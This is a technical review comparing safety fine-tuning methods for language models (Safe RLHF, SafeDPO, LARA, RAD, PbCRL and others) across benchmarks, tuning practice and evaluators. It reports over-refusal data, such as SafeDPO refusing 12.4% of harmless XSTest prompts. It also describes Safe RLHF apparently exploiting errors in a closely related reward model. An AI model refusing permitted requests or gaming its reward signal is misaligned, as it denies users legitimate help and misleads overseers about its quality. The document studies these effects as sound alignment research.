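*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares Safe RLHF with SafeDPO itself. The paper's method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. Its most successful form samples several responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. LARA calculates λ in advance from stored responses, much as MoCAN does.

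Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on Alpaca and used the result as the reference model for all methods. They trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails, then evaluated the finished models on 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts, using the unified models and GPT-4o-mini to score them. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness on both sets of scores. LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless on the unified models' scores, and the two were comparable on GPT-4o-mini's. The paper plots these results but doesn't give the numerical scores, so the size of Safe RLHF's lead is uncertain.

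This is the most direct outside check on Kim and colleagues' result, and it suggests the opposite. But the SafeDPO baseline may have lacked its margin term. Chittepu and colleagues found no public implementation of SafeDPO, so they wrote a script to relabel the pairs and ran the Safe RLHF project's DPO code on them. They used SafeDPO's published settings but describe no change to the DPO loss, which ordinarily has no margin term. Omitting it could matter a great deal, judging by how much the margin helped DPO-SAFEBETTER in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

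Both outside experiments also started from models fine-tuned only on Alpaca, so the stored responses may have resembled the model's own writing less than they did in Kim and colleagues' experiment. That mismatch should hurt offline methods more than Safe RLHF, but neither group tested this.

The group behind LARA is not entirely neutral either, because three of its members, Chittepu, Joshi and Niekum, have developed improved versions of Safe RLHF. One of these, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on expected cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

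### Improved online methods

Another version from the same group is RAD, the method in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026). RAD replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on the whole distribution of costs:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_\theta(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

$Q_\theta(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of the policy's responses stay at or below, and $Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ is the same for the reference model. The + sign means only improvements count. The weights $w(q)$ can emphasize the worst responses. With equal weights, a model could still meet the condition by making its safe responses even safer, a weakness shared by limits on average cost.

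The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each method and set Safe RLHF's cost threshold to −10 to match RAD's target. Their cost model, which they had also used in training, classified 93% of Safe RLHF's responses as safe, compared with 55% for the SFT model. The RAD versions ranged from 88% to 97%, and the one with equal weights reached 92%, so changing the form of the constraint didn't help by itself. Three versions that emphasize high costs reached about 96% with roughly the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF. Part of that gain could come from the optimizer, because RAD uses a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than Safe RLHF's PPO.

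Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, change the cost model. Their method, PbCRL, trains it to score unsafe examples above a positive margin, not just above zero, so that rare and serious failures weigh more in the average. It also rewards the cost model for spreading out its scores. Most of their tests use simulated robots, where the true cost is known. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 20, a policy trained with Safe RLHF's cost-learning method had a true average cost of 26.97, compared with 18.50 for PbCRL. Language experiments have no true cost to check against, so an error like this could go unnoticed.

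Their preliminary language test used Llama-3.2-1B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge for win rates.

| Method | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.5% | 60.7% | 2.78 | −0.57 |
| Safe RLHF | 79.4% | 76.5% | 4.05 | −2.97 |
| PbCRL | 80.7% | 82.1% | 4.22 | −3.03 |

PbCRL leads Safe RLHF by 5.6 points on harmlessness, although its average cost is only 0.06 lower. The PPO model earned less reward than Safe RLHF, which is odd if it was trained on reward alone, since Safe RLHF also had to limit cost. This suggests a poorly tuned baseline or large differences between runs, and either would make PbCRL's small lead in reward hard to trust.

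Neither the RAD experiments nor this one includes an offline constrained baseline, so they can't show directly whether a better online method would match SafeDPO. The better RAD versions cut the unsafe share from 7% to 4%. In Kim and colleagues' test, Safe RLHF gave 88 unsafe responses and SafeDPO gave 25. The same proportional cut would reduce the 88 to roughly 50, closing a little over half of the gap. This is only a guess, because the base models, prompts and cost models all differ. In the two outside experiments, Safe RLHF was already ahead on harmlessness or on the overall trade-off, so there was no such gap to close.

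### Who tuned each side

Researchers try several settings while developing a method, but often run a baseline only once, with the settings from its original paper. This favours the new method even when everyone acts in good faith. Suppose the harmless ratio varies across settings with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of five settings will score about 2.3 points above the mean, while a single baseline run will score no better than the mean. If the researchers choose the best setting using the test prompts, some of that lead is luck and will disappear on new prompts.

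| Study | Settings for Safe RLHF | Settings for the offline constrained method |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Released Beaver-v1 | λ adjusted over repeated training; best model within the cost limit |
| Huang and colleagues | Released Beaver-v1 | Several values of λ |
| Wachi and colleagues | Released Beaver models | 19 models with different settings |
| Kim and colleagues | Published settings with a smaller batch | Several margins |
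| Liang and colleagues | One list of PPO settings for three base models | Shared DPO settings; BFPO's loss rewritten |
| Chittepu and colleagues | Published settings; threshold chosen for the base model | Published settings |

None of these groups tuned both Safe RLHF and an offline constrained method. Comparisons with the released Beaver models come closest to this, in that each method's own designers had tuned it. But the Beaver team tuned its models for its own evaluation, not for the later groups' prompts and judges.

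Outside groups have no incentive to favour SafeDPO or BFPO, but they may still tune the methods they compare unequally. Liang and colleagues tried several strengths for their preference vectors on validation data and chose 1, but they describe no similar search for the baselines. Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF the same cost threshold as LARA, −4 for Llama. That value suited LARA, which could not reach an average cost of −5 by choosing among 20 responses. Safe RLHF still had the best trade-off, so its lead doesn't depend on a threshold chosen in its favour.

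In their robot experiments, Li and colleagues tried four different thresholds for the policy that used Safe RLHF's cost learning. Stricter thresholds lowered its true cost but left it with a worse trade-off than PbCRL. The SafeDPO experiment needs a similar search over Safe RLHF's settings.

Some groups compare offline methods only with each other. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train on BeaverTails with a method that adjusts each update when the helpfulness and harmlessness losses conflict. They exclude methods that need online sampling as not directly comparable. They chose the strength of the adjustment separately for different groups of models, from 0.4 to 0.8. One of their baselines, DPO with a weighted sum of the two losses, has no such setting to tune.

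## Trade-off curves and over-refusal

One model dominates another if it is at least as helpful and at least as harmless, and better on at least one of the two. SafeDPO dominates the retrained Safe RLHF model on the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts, but that result covers only one trained model from each method. Because a developer can make either method safer or more helpful by changing its settings, choosing between them requires comparing their whole trade-off curves.

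Suppose two methods reach these harmless ratios at three levels of helpfulness:

| Helpfulness | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 90% |
| 5 | 85% | 87% |
| 7 | 60% | 75% |

If researchers trained each method once and both models scored 3 on helpfulness, A's model would dominate B's. B would still be the better choice for a developer who wants a helpfulness of 5 or 7. If one model is safer and the other more helpful, the two could lie on the same trade-off curve. A single model may also perform well below its method's best because of a poor setting or an unlucky run.

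### What moves each method along its curve

In Safe RLHF, the developer chooses the cost threshold and training finds λ. Kim and colleagues point out that the starting value of λ and its learning rate also need tuning. These two settings can change the result of a run of limited length, though they don't change the target.

| Method | Setting | Change that favours safety | New training for each value? |
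|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Cost threshold, −d | Lower | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with fixed weights | Weight on cost, ν | Higher | Yes |
| C-DPO | λ | Higher | Yes |
| MoCAN and PeCAN | Safety margin b, or λ directly | Higher | Yes, but the stored scores can be reused to find λ |
| SACPO | β/λ | Lower | Second stage only |
| P-SACPO | Mixing ratio, q | Higher | No |
| SafeDPO | Margin, Δ | Higher, in practice | Yes |

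For a fixed λ, the ideal policy has the highest KL-penalized reward of any policy with the same average safety. Varying λ therefore traces the best possible trade-off curve. C-DPO, MoCAN and SACPO would share this ideal curve if they used the same reward, cost, reference model and β, so any gap between them in practice must come from the data, errors in the scores or imperfect training.

SafeDPO is different because its hard constraint leaves only one ideal policy for each β, and Δ has no effect on that policy. A developer can trade a little safety for more helpfulness only by relying on the side effects of imperfect training.

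The effect of λ also varies along the curve. A result that Huang and colleagues prove about their dual function implies that

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[g]=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}(g(x,y))\big]$$

where $g$ is the safety score. Average safety rises fastest when the model's responses to the same prompt differ most in safety. If a model splits evenly between a harmful answer with a safety of −1 and a refusal with a safety of 1, the variance is 1. With β = 0.1, raising λ by 0.01 then adds about 0.1 to average safety. Once the model refuses nearly every time, the variance is close to zero and a larger λ achieves little. Evenly spaced values of λ can therefore leave large gaps in the middle of a curve.

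### Seven fixed weights against a moving multiplier

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai and colleagues compared their method with another online approach, reinforcement learning on reward minus ν times cost, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They measured win rates against Alpaca-7B. The two lowest values of ν improved helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and the three highest did the opposite. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

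This is useful evidence for adjusting λ during training, but in theory a fixed weight should do just as well. Huang and colleagues show that the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one with λ fixed at its optimal value. The best fixed weight could lie between two of the seven values. Alternatively, adjusting λ might help training reach a good policy by putting more weight on safety while costs are high and less once they fall.

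The poor results at high ν could also partly reflect a relatively weak KL penalty. Safe RLHF divides its combined update by 1 + λ, but the formula for the fixed weights has no such division. Unless the training code rescales the scores, a weight of 100 makes the penalty for drifting from the reference model almost irrelevant.

MoCAN, SACPO and SafeDPO don't adjust a multiplier λ during training. If adjusting λ explains Safe RLHF's lead over the fixed weights, these offline methods may be missing a valuable feature. But the experiment used reinforcement learning for both the adjusted λ and the fixed weights, so it can't show whether adjusting λ would help DPO.

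### MoCAN and PeCAN under a different evaluator

Kim and colleagues retrained MoCAN and PeCAN at several values of λ with the official code. They scored the models with the unified reward and cost models, on the same normalized helpfulness scale as SafeDPO.

| Method | λ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.63% | 4.33 |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.88% | 3.94 |
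| PeCAN | 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.38% | −0.38 |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.75% | −0.24 |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.13% | −0.91 |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.13% | −1.59 |
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.50% | −1.64 |

PeCAN covers a wide range of helpfulness scores but has no results between 0.85 and 5.35. Safe RLHF (4.23) and SafeDPO (4.61) both fall in this gap. A straight line between the two nearest PeCAN models would put the harmless ratio at about 58% for a helpfulness of 4.23, far below Safe RLHF's 88.97%. The real curve could bend well above that line, and testing one or two more values of λ would show whether it does.

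At the safe end of the trade-off curve, PeCAN at λ = 1.0 has almost the same harmless ratio as Safe RLHF, but Safe RLHF scores 3.38 points higher on the helpfulness scale. This gap is about 1.94 in raw reward, so under the Bradley-Terry model, Safe RLHF's response would be preferred as more helpful in about 87% of comparisons. SafeDPO dominates both of the safer PeCAN models.

As λ goes from 0.1 to 2, MoCAN's harmless ratio stays between 40% and 50%, and its average harmlessness rises by only 1.40. In Huang and colleagues' test, the same change in λ raised average safety by more than 6 points. They used the version 1.0 cost model, which also supplied MoCAN's training scores, so some of that gain may not carry over to another evaluator. A problem with the retraining may also explain part of the difference. Testing larger values of λ would show whether MoCAN can reach a 90% harmless ratio on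 the unified cost model.

The MoCAN model at λ = 2.0 also dominates the one at λ = 0.1, since it is equally helpful and 9.25 points safer. A study that tested MoCAN only at λ = 0.1 would have underestimated the method.

DPO-SAFEBETTER only filters the training pairs, yet it is at least as safe as all four MoCAN models and much more helpful, with a helpfulness score of 9.08. However, Kim and colleagues trained MoCAN and PeCAN from Alpaca-7B without the extra fine-tuning on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K that their own DPO models and Safe RLHF received, which could explain part of the gap.

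### Merging two models

P-SACPO gives the clearest offline trade-off curve because Wachi and colleagues also tested the two models it merges, which are the curve's end points at q = 0 and q = 1. Moving from q = 0 to q = 0.75 raised the harmlessness win rate by 27.8 points and lowered the helpfulness win rate by only 2.8. Moving from q = 0.75 to q = 1 raised harmlessness by another 2.5 points but lowered helpfulness by 13.7. With so few test prompts, it is uncertain exactly where the curve bends, but stopping short of q = 1 looks worthwhile.

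Wachi and colleagues also merged two models trained separately, one for helpfulness and one for safety. They tested three mixes. The first had win rates of 81.6% for helpfulness and 58.8% for harmlessness, the second 75.9% and 61.7%, and the third 69.4% and 69.0%. P-SACPO at q = 0.75 scored 76.4% and 76.8%, higher on both measures than the second and third mixes. The first mix beat P-SACPO at q = 0.25 on both measures, but by less than the margin of error. Wachi and colleagues conclude that P-SACPO is better than this simpler merging. The results support that conclusion at the safer end of the curve but not at the most helpful end.

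### A margin can improve both scores

Kim and colleagues added SafeDPO's margin to three ordinary DPO models to test whether the margin alone could explain SafeDPO's safety. Each cell gives helpfulness, followed by harmless ratio.

| Method | Δ = 0 | Δ = 2 | Δ = 5 | Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO-HELPFUL | 10.00; 38.60% | 9.98; 43.75% | 9.60; 49.50% | 9.18; 51.63% |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 9.04; 50.50% | 8.84; 56.00% | 8.90; 60.50% | 8.82; 62.13% |
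| DPO-HARMLESS | 1.04; 76.82% | 1.62; 86.25% | 3.11; 90.13% | 3.43; 93.88% |

In DPO-HELPFUL, the margin strengthens training on pairs that prefer a safe response to an unsafe one and weakens training on pairs that prefer the unsafe response. With Δ = 10, the pairs that prefer the unsafe response start with an influence of about 0.00005, compared with 0.5 without a margin, so they have almost no effect on training. DPO-SAFEBETTER does something close to this by deleting pairs, and the results are similar, at 51.63% harmless for DPO-HELPFUL with Δ = 10 and 50.50% for DPO-SAFEBETTER with Δ = 0. Unlike SafeDPO, neither method reverses the unsafe preferences.

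DPO-HARMLESS does better on both measures at Δ = 10 than at Δ = 0. The margin puts more emphasis on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, relative to pairs of safe responses ranked by harmlessness. That could help because ranking safe responses by harmlessness may reward bland answers, whereas the safe response in a mixed pair is often the more helpful one under this dataset's labels. Kim and colleagues don't test this explanation.

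They describe the safety gains from Δ as modest and insufficient to match SafeDPO. "Modest" understates the DPO-HARMLESS result, where the margin closes 17.06 of the 20.42 points separating the model from SafeDPO's 97.24%. SafeDPO, with a helpfulness of 4.86, is still both safer and more helpful. But DPO-HARMLESS uses no helpfulness labels, and at Δ = 10 it is 4.91 points safer than the retrained Safe RLHF model and 0.80 lower on the helpfulness scale, so neither of those two dominates the other.

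Kim and colleagues plot SafeDPO's results with the margin Δ set to 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20. They report high harmless ratios at every setting, and say that SafeDPO without a margin (Δ = 0) is comparable to Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmless ratio. If so, most of SafeDPO's 7.9-point lead in the main comparison comes from the margin, and a missing margin could also explain its weaker result in Chittepu and colleagues' test.

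### The missing online curve

None of the papers comparing Safe RLHF with C-DPO, MoCAN, SACPO, PD-DPO, BFPO or SafeDPO reports sweeps of both Safe RLHF's cost threshold and the offline method's settings. The three Beaver models don't form a sweep, because each round changed the starting model and added new labels and prompts.

Li and colleagues varied the threshold, but only for simulated robots. For language models, the evidence consists of curves for offline methods compared with single points for online ones. This can show that an offline method beats a particular Safe RLHF model, but not that it is better at every level of safety a developer might choose.

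The untested part of the online curve matters most at higher helpfulness. For example, a looser threshold might give a Safe RLHF model with a helpfulness of 6 and a harmless ratio of 80%. SafeDPO has no direct setting for reaching that region. Some developers would reject such a model as too dangerous, but others might reasonably choose it, particularly with a separate filter for harmful answers.

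A fair test would start both methods from the same model, give each the same number of tuning runs, and compare harmless ratios at matched levels of helpfulness. The researchers should choose the settings on one set of prompts and report results on another. They would also need several random seeds per setting to tell a real bend in the curve from an unusually good or bad run.

### Refusing harmless requests

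XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, including questions such as how to kill someone in the video game Call of Duty, and 200 unsafe prompts. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the judge and counted both partial and full refusals of the safe prompts as over-refusals.

| Method | Safe prompts refused | Harmless responses to unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-HELPFUL | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 0.4% | 26.5% |
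| DPO-HARMLESS | 4.0% | 81.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SACPO | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| P-SACPO | 1.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

SafeDPO no longer dominates Safe RLHF here. It refused 31 safe prompts and gave no harmful answers, while Safe RLHF refused 8 safe prompts and gave 31 harmful answers. The difference in over-refusal is 9.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.6 to 13.8 if we treat the two samples as independent, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. SafeDPO's perfect safety score doesn't rule out a small failure rate, because a model that fails on 1% of unsafe prompts would have about a 13% chance of passing all 200.

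The better model depends on the requests it will receive. On XSTest, switching from Safe RLHF to SafeDPO prevents 31 harmful answers and adds 23 unnecessary refusals. In a service with 99 harmless questions that sound dangerous for every dangerous one, the same rates would mean about 59 extra refusals per harmful answer prevented. That could still be worthwhile if the harmful answers were instructions for serious violence, but probably not if they were mild insults. Ordinary requests resemble dangerous ones much less than XSTest's safe prompts do, so they should trigger fewer refusals.

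The retrained Safe RLHF model refused two more safe prompts than SACPO and five more than P-SACPO, differences too small to rank the three methods. The results therefore give little support to Wachi and colleagues' claim that Safe RLHF often suffers from exaggerated safety.

### Does the hard constraint cause over-refusal?

Kim and colleagues attribute SafeDPO's extra refusals to its hard constraint. They argue that the model may become cautious about borderline prompts because the ideal policy gives unsafe responses zero probability. Methods with an expected-cost constraint can still give potentially unsafe responses a small probability, which may reduce over-refusal.

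The ideal policies behave differently. A normal answer to the Call of Duty question is safe, so the hard constraint doesn't penalise it and the policy can favour it for its higher reward. An expected-cost constraint can make the policy favour refusal. Suppose the answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of −2, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −10. At λ = 0.5, reward minus λ times cost is 4 for the answer and 5 for the refusal. Both responses are safe, but the refusal scores higher because its very low cost helps offset harmful answers elsewhere.

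The explanation is more plausible for a real network trained on imperfect labels, because a wrong label can teach SafeDPO to refuse an acceptable request. The model may also learn to associate words such as "kill" with refusal when few training prompts use them innocently. In these cases the over-refusal comes from how the model generalizes, and the hard constraint contributes by making each safety label decisive.

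DPO-HARMLESS has neither a hard constraint nor an expected-cost constraint, yet it refuses 4% of the safe prompts, about the same as Safe RLHF, so low over-refusal doesn't require an expected-cost constraint. But DPO-HARMLESS also gives harmful answers to 18.5% of the unsafe prompts, so it may refuse less simply because its safety training was weaker. Every method in the table that answers between 81% and 86% of unsafe prompts harmlessly has low over-refusal, and any of them might refuse more safe prompts if trained to answer nearly all unsafe prompts harmlessly.

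Safe RLHF may also have an advantage because its standard training continues to use the original fine-tuning examples, which could help the model retain its ability to answer ordinary questions. SafeDPO's loss has no term for these examples. SACPO's loss doesn't either, so this difference can't explain SACPO's low over-refusal, although the released SACPO models also had a different starting point.

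The margin is the easiest of these explanations to test, because Δ changes the training pressure without changing the ideal policy. Kim and colleagues could run SafeDPO with Δ = 0 and DPO-HARMLESS with Δ = 10 on XSTest. If over-refusal fell sharply for SafeDPO and rose for DPO-HARMLESS, the margin would be a better explanation than the hard constraint. Training Safe RLHF with stricter thresholds would show whether it can approach 100% harmlessness on the unsafe prompts while refusing fewer safe ones than SafeDPO.

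## What happens when the cost model or judge changes

SafeDPO's 7.9-point lead over the retrained Safe RLHF model in harmless ratio comes from the unified cost model alone. Kim and colleagues also compared the two methods using GPT-4, GPT-5.1, human annotators, and an older pair of reward and cost models. SafeDPO had the larger share of safe responses each time, but its lead fell to 3.4 points with GPT-4 and to 1.1 points with human annotators, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The helpfulness results depend even more on the evaluator.

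### Scoring Safe RLHF with its own kind of reward model

According to Kim and colleagues, the older pair, the version 1.0 reward and cost models, closely resembles the pair that guided the Safe RLHF rerun, with nearly identical training data, architecture and settings for the reward model. Scoring Safe RLHF with the older pair is therefore close to grading it on the same scores it was trained to improve.

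On the helpfulness scale here, the lowest-scoring model gets 0 and the highest gets 10. The last column repeats the unified cost model's averages for comparison.

| Method | Helpfulness, v1.0 | Harmless ratio, v1.0 | Average harmlessness, v1.0 | Average harmlessness, unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.19 | 45.25% | −1.00 | −0.77 |
| DPO-HELPFUL | 4.85 | 36.00% | −3.53 | −2.23 |
| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 4.16 | 48.88% | −0.53 | −0.20 |
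| DPO-HARMLESS | 0.00 | 73.00% | 3.96 | 3.14 |
| Safe RLHF | 10.00 | 91.25% | 11.82 | 3.63 |
| SafeDPO | 1.35 | 96.00% | 7.65 | 5.97 |

Under the unified models, Safe RLHF trails SafeDPO on helpfulness, average harmlessness and harmless ratio. Without those models, Safe RLHF leads by a wide margin on helpfulness and average harmlessness, but SafeDPO still has the higher harmless ratio.

Kim and colleagues conclude that Safe RLHF overfitted to its evaluator. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well, including responses that score well only because of errors in the reward model. An evaluator with different weaknesses does not give those responses high scores, but a second reward model with the same data and design probably will, because it is likely to share many of the same errors.

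The numbers fit this explanation well. For the five models other than Safe RLHF, the version 1.0 average is close to 1.34 times the unified average minus 0.27, with errors of at most about 0.3. The same formula predicts 4.6 for Safe RLHF, which actually scored 11.82. Safe RLHF's helpfulness score is just as odd, at more than twice that of DPO-HELPFUL, which was trained only for helpfulness.

The harmless ratio changes far less. Safe RLHF gains 2.3 points when the evaluator changes from the unified cost model to version 1.0, while the other five models lose between 0.2 and 2.7. So most of the extra harmlessness must come from lower costs on responses that both cost models already classify as harmless. This is a practical reason to prefer the harmless ratio when a method has trained against a cost model closely related to the evaluator.

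The problem also affects the earlier comparison between C-DPO and Beaver-v1, because Liu and colleagues evaluated both with the version 1.0 models. They measured an average cost of −11.64 for Beaver-v1, almost the same as the −11.82 for the retrained Safe RLHF model here. C-DPO also used the version 1.0 scores, but only to relabel stored responses, so its training had less opportunity to find new text that those models score too favorably. If the version 1.0 cost model understates Beaver-v1's cost as much as it does the retrained model's, Beaver-v1's measured lead over C-DPO on cost is too large.

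### Whether the unified models favour SafeDPO

The bias could also favor SafeDPO. Dai and colleagues trained the unified models on labels from all three rounds of Safe RLHF. SafeDPO was trained directly on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, which the same group released with the same kinds of labels. If the two sets overlap, or if their annotators had the same labeling habits, SafeDPO and its evaluator could make the same mistakes. For example, if annotators often marked vague advice about a crime as safe, SafeDPO would learn to give such advice and the unified cost model would learn to score it as safe.

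Kim and colleagues call the unified models independent evaluators but don't report how much the labels overlap. Their Safe RLHF model also learned from PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, through its own reward and cost models, so any shared labels should help both methods. SafeDPO might still benefit more, because it trains on the labels directly.

GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and newly recruited annotators provide a better test because none of them learned to judge safety from these labels. Both GPT models rated SafeDPO safer, and the annotators rated it about equally safe. The shared labels are therefore probably not the only reason SafeDPO leads under the unified models, but they could have made its lead look larger.

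### GPT-4 under three sets of instructions

In the main evaluation, GPT-4 judged one response at a time. The table lists the models from highest to lowest harmless ratio.

| Method | Harmless ratio | Average harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 100% | 9.92 | 8.14 |
| Safe RLHF | 96.62% | 9.57 | 7.68 |
| SACPO | 96.12% | 9.49 | 7.59 |
| P-SACPO | 94.11% | 9.34 | 7.69 |
| DPO-HARMLESS | 83.83% | 8.42 | 6.69 |
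| DPO-SAFEBETTER | 58.65% | 6.17 | 5.43 |
| SFT | 53.01% | 5.61 | 4.25 |
| DPO-HELPFUL | 43.36% | 4.71 | 4.32 |

GPT-4 judged 27 of Safe RLHF's 798 responses unsafe and none of SafeDPO's. The unified cost model had classified 88 of Safe RLHF's and 25 of SafeDPO's as unsafe, so GPT-4 flagged fewer responses from both methods. The difference between the methods under GPT-4 is very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts, with a 95% interval of about 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. It is clearly smaller than the difference under the unified cost model.

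Both SACPO models have higher average harmlessness than Safe RLHF under the unified cost model, but slightly lower average harmlessness under GPT-4. P-SACPO has a lower harmless ratio than Safe RLHF under both evaluators.

Kim and colleagues then compared each method with the SFT model under three sets of instructions: their own, those from the Safe RLHF paper, and those from the paper that introduced MoCAN. Under the last two, GPT-4 sees both responses together. These are the win rates against SFT, counting each tie as half a win.

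| Instructions | Harmlessness, Safe RLHF | Harmlessness, SafeDPO | Helpfulness, Safe RLHF | Helpfulness, SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO paper | 69.4% | 72.8% | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| Safe RLHF paper | 88.3% | 93.8% | 86.2% | 91.9% |
| MoCAN paper | 78.4% | 92.7% | 71.9% | 92.2% |

SafeDPO leads in all six comparisons, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the instructions. Its lead on helpfulness is between five and six points with the first two sets of instructions and about 20 points with the third.

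Individual scores can be unstable. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to punch a sloppy colleague, and Safe RLHF's response advises against it and suggests talking to him. GPT-4 gave this response 10 for helpfulness under the SafeDPO paper's instructions and 1 under the MoCAN paper's. Under the MoCAN instructions, it gave 8 or 9 to much the same advice from MoCAN, SafeDPO and two DPO models. A single example can't show how common such scores are, but it is a good reason not to rely on the 20-point gap.

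### GPT-5.1 compares the models directly

After a reviewer asked for direct comparisons, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 choose between SafeDPO's response and each baseline's, using the instructions from the Safe RLHF paper.

| Baseline | Harmlessness: SafeDPO wins | Harmlessness: baseline wins | Helpfulness: SafeDPO wins | Helpfulness: baseline wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 57.88% | 36.38% | 65.88% | 34.13% |
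| P-SACPO | 72.00% | 21.50% | 70.75% | 29.25% |
| SACPO | 74.75% | 19.50% | 76.00% | 23.63% |

Of all the baselines, including the DPO models, Safe RLHF came closest to SafeDPO on both criteria. This is indirect evidence that GPT-5.1 would also rate Safe RLHF above the two SACPO models.

SafeDPO leads Safe RLHF on harmlessness by 21.5 points with GPT-5.1 as judge and by 3.4 points with GPT-4, but the two figures measure different things. GPT-4 had judged both responses safe on 771 of the 798 prompts. Even if GPT-5.1 is stricter, most of its choices were probably between two acceptable responses that differed only slightly in caution or explanation. The win rate shows which style GPT-5.1 chooses more often and is weak evidence of how much harm SafeDPO prevents.

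### Judges mark harmful answers as unhelpful

The helpfulness scores have another problem, which Kim and colleagues document themselves. GPT-4 sometimes rated a safe response as more helpful than one that gave the user what they asked for. When a user asked for the best scams, DPO-HELPFUL listed eight and described how they work, while SafeDPO advised against scams and suggested legal ways to earn money. GPT-4 gave DPO-HELPFUL 1 or 2 for helpfulness, depending on the instructions, and gave SafeDPO between 8 and 10. When another user asked how to hack a smart toaster, DPO-HELPFUL's detailed answer scored between 1 and 4, and SafeDPO's refusal scored 8.

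GPT-5.1's written explanations show the same tendency. One question was based on the stereotype that Asian people are smarter than others. GPT-5.1 gave SafeDPO's answer a helpfulness score of 8 for rejecting the stereotype and DPO-HELPFUL's answer a 2 for trying to explain it. One reason it gave for the low score was the harm of reinforcing a racial generalization. Accuracy was also at issue, so this case is less clear than the scams.

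The same pattern appears in the average scores. Across the eight models in the GPT-4 table, the rank correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness is 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order, compared with −0.12 under the unified reward and cost models. GPT-4 rates DPO-HARMLESS as much more helpful than DPO-HELPFUL, while the unified reward model ranks them the other way around. On safety-sensitive prompts, GPT-4's helpfulness score therefore adds little information beyond its harmlessness score.

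Someone who asks how to run a scam may be better served by legal alternatives, and a developer may want a judge that rates such answers as more helpful. But a constrained method is supposed to trade helpfulness against harm, and a judge that combines them in one score can't measure that trade-off.

To separate helpfulness from safety, Kim and colleagues repeated the GPT-5.1 helpfulness comparison using only pairs in which both responses were safe. SafeDPO won 59.66% of these pairs and Safe RLHF 40.34%, compared with 65.88% and 34.13% in the original comparison. Excluding pairs with an unsafe response cut SafeDPO's lead over an even split by about two-fifths, from 15.9 points to 9.7.

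The rest is some evidence that SafeDPO's safe responses are more useful, but keeping only pairs where both responses are safe doesn't completely remove the influence of safety. GPT-5.1 also preferred SafeDPO to DPO-HELPFUL in 62.11% of these pairs, even though the unified reward model gives DPO-HELPFUL more than twice SafeDPO's normalized helpfulness. The judge may still favor caution among responses it classifies as safe. Comparing helpfulness on ordinary requests, where safety hardly matters, would avoid this problem.

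### What the human annotators found

In the human study, five annotators labelled 200 responses from each model, two for each of 100 prompts.

| Method | Share labelled safe | Share labelled helpful |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.430 | 0.868 |
| Safe RLHF | 0.932 | 0.497 |
| SafeDPO | 0.943 | 0.499 |

Kim and colleagues describe SafeDPO's safety as comparable to Safe RLHF's. If every annotator labelled every response, each method received 1,000 labels for each criterion, and SafeDPO's lead would be 11 labels on safety and 2 on helpfulness.

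Five labels for the same response aren't independent, because a clearly dangerous answer will get five similar verdicts. Treating the 200 responses as the sample gives a standard error for the safety difference of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.943\times0.057}{200}+\frac{0.932\times0.068}{200}}\approx 0.024$$

or a margin of about 4.7 points either way. The true difference could plausibly be anything from a 3.6-point lead for Safe RLHF to a 5.8-point lead for SafeDPO. For helpfulness, the margin is up to about 10 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a safety difference as small as 1.1 points, the study would have needed about 7,600 responses from each method.

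The result does not prove that the methods are equally safe. It is consistent with the 3.4-point gap that GPT-4 found, but harder to reconcile with the 7.9-point gap. Both comparisons are inexact because the annotators saw fewer prompts and newly generated responses. The annotators also labelled 5.7% of SafeDPO's responses unsafe on average, so the 100% score from GPT-4 overstates SafeDPO's safety.

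SFT ranks last on helpfulness under the unified reward model and GPT-4 but first among the annotators. The rankings differ because the annotators' instructions counted practical but harmful advice as helpful. Under this definition, a model that refuses dangerous requests has to score poorly when most of the prompts are dangerous requests.

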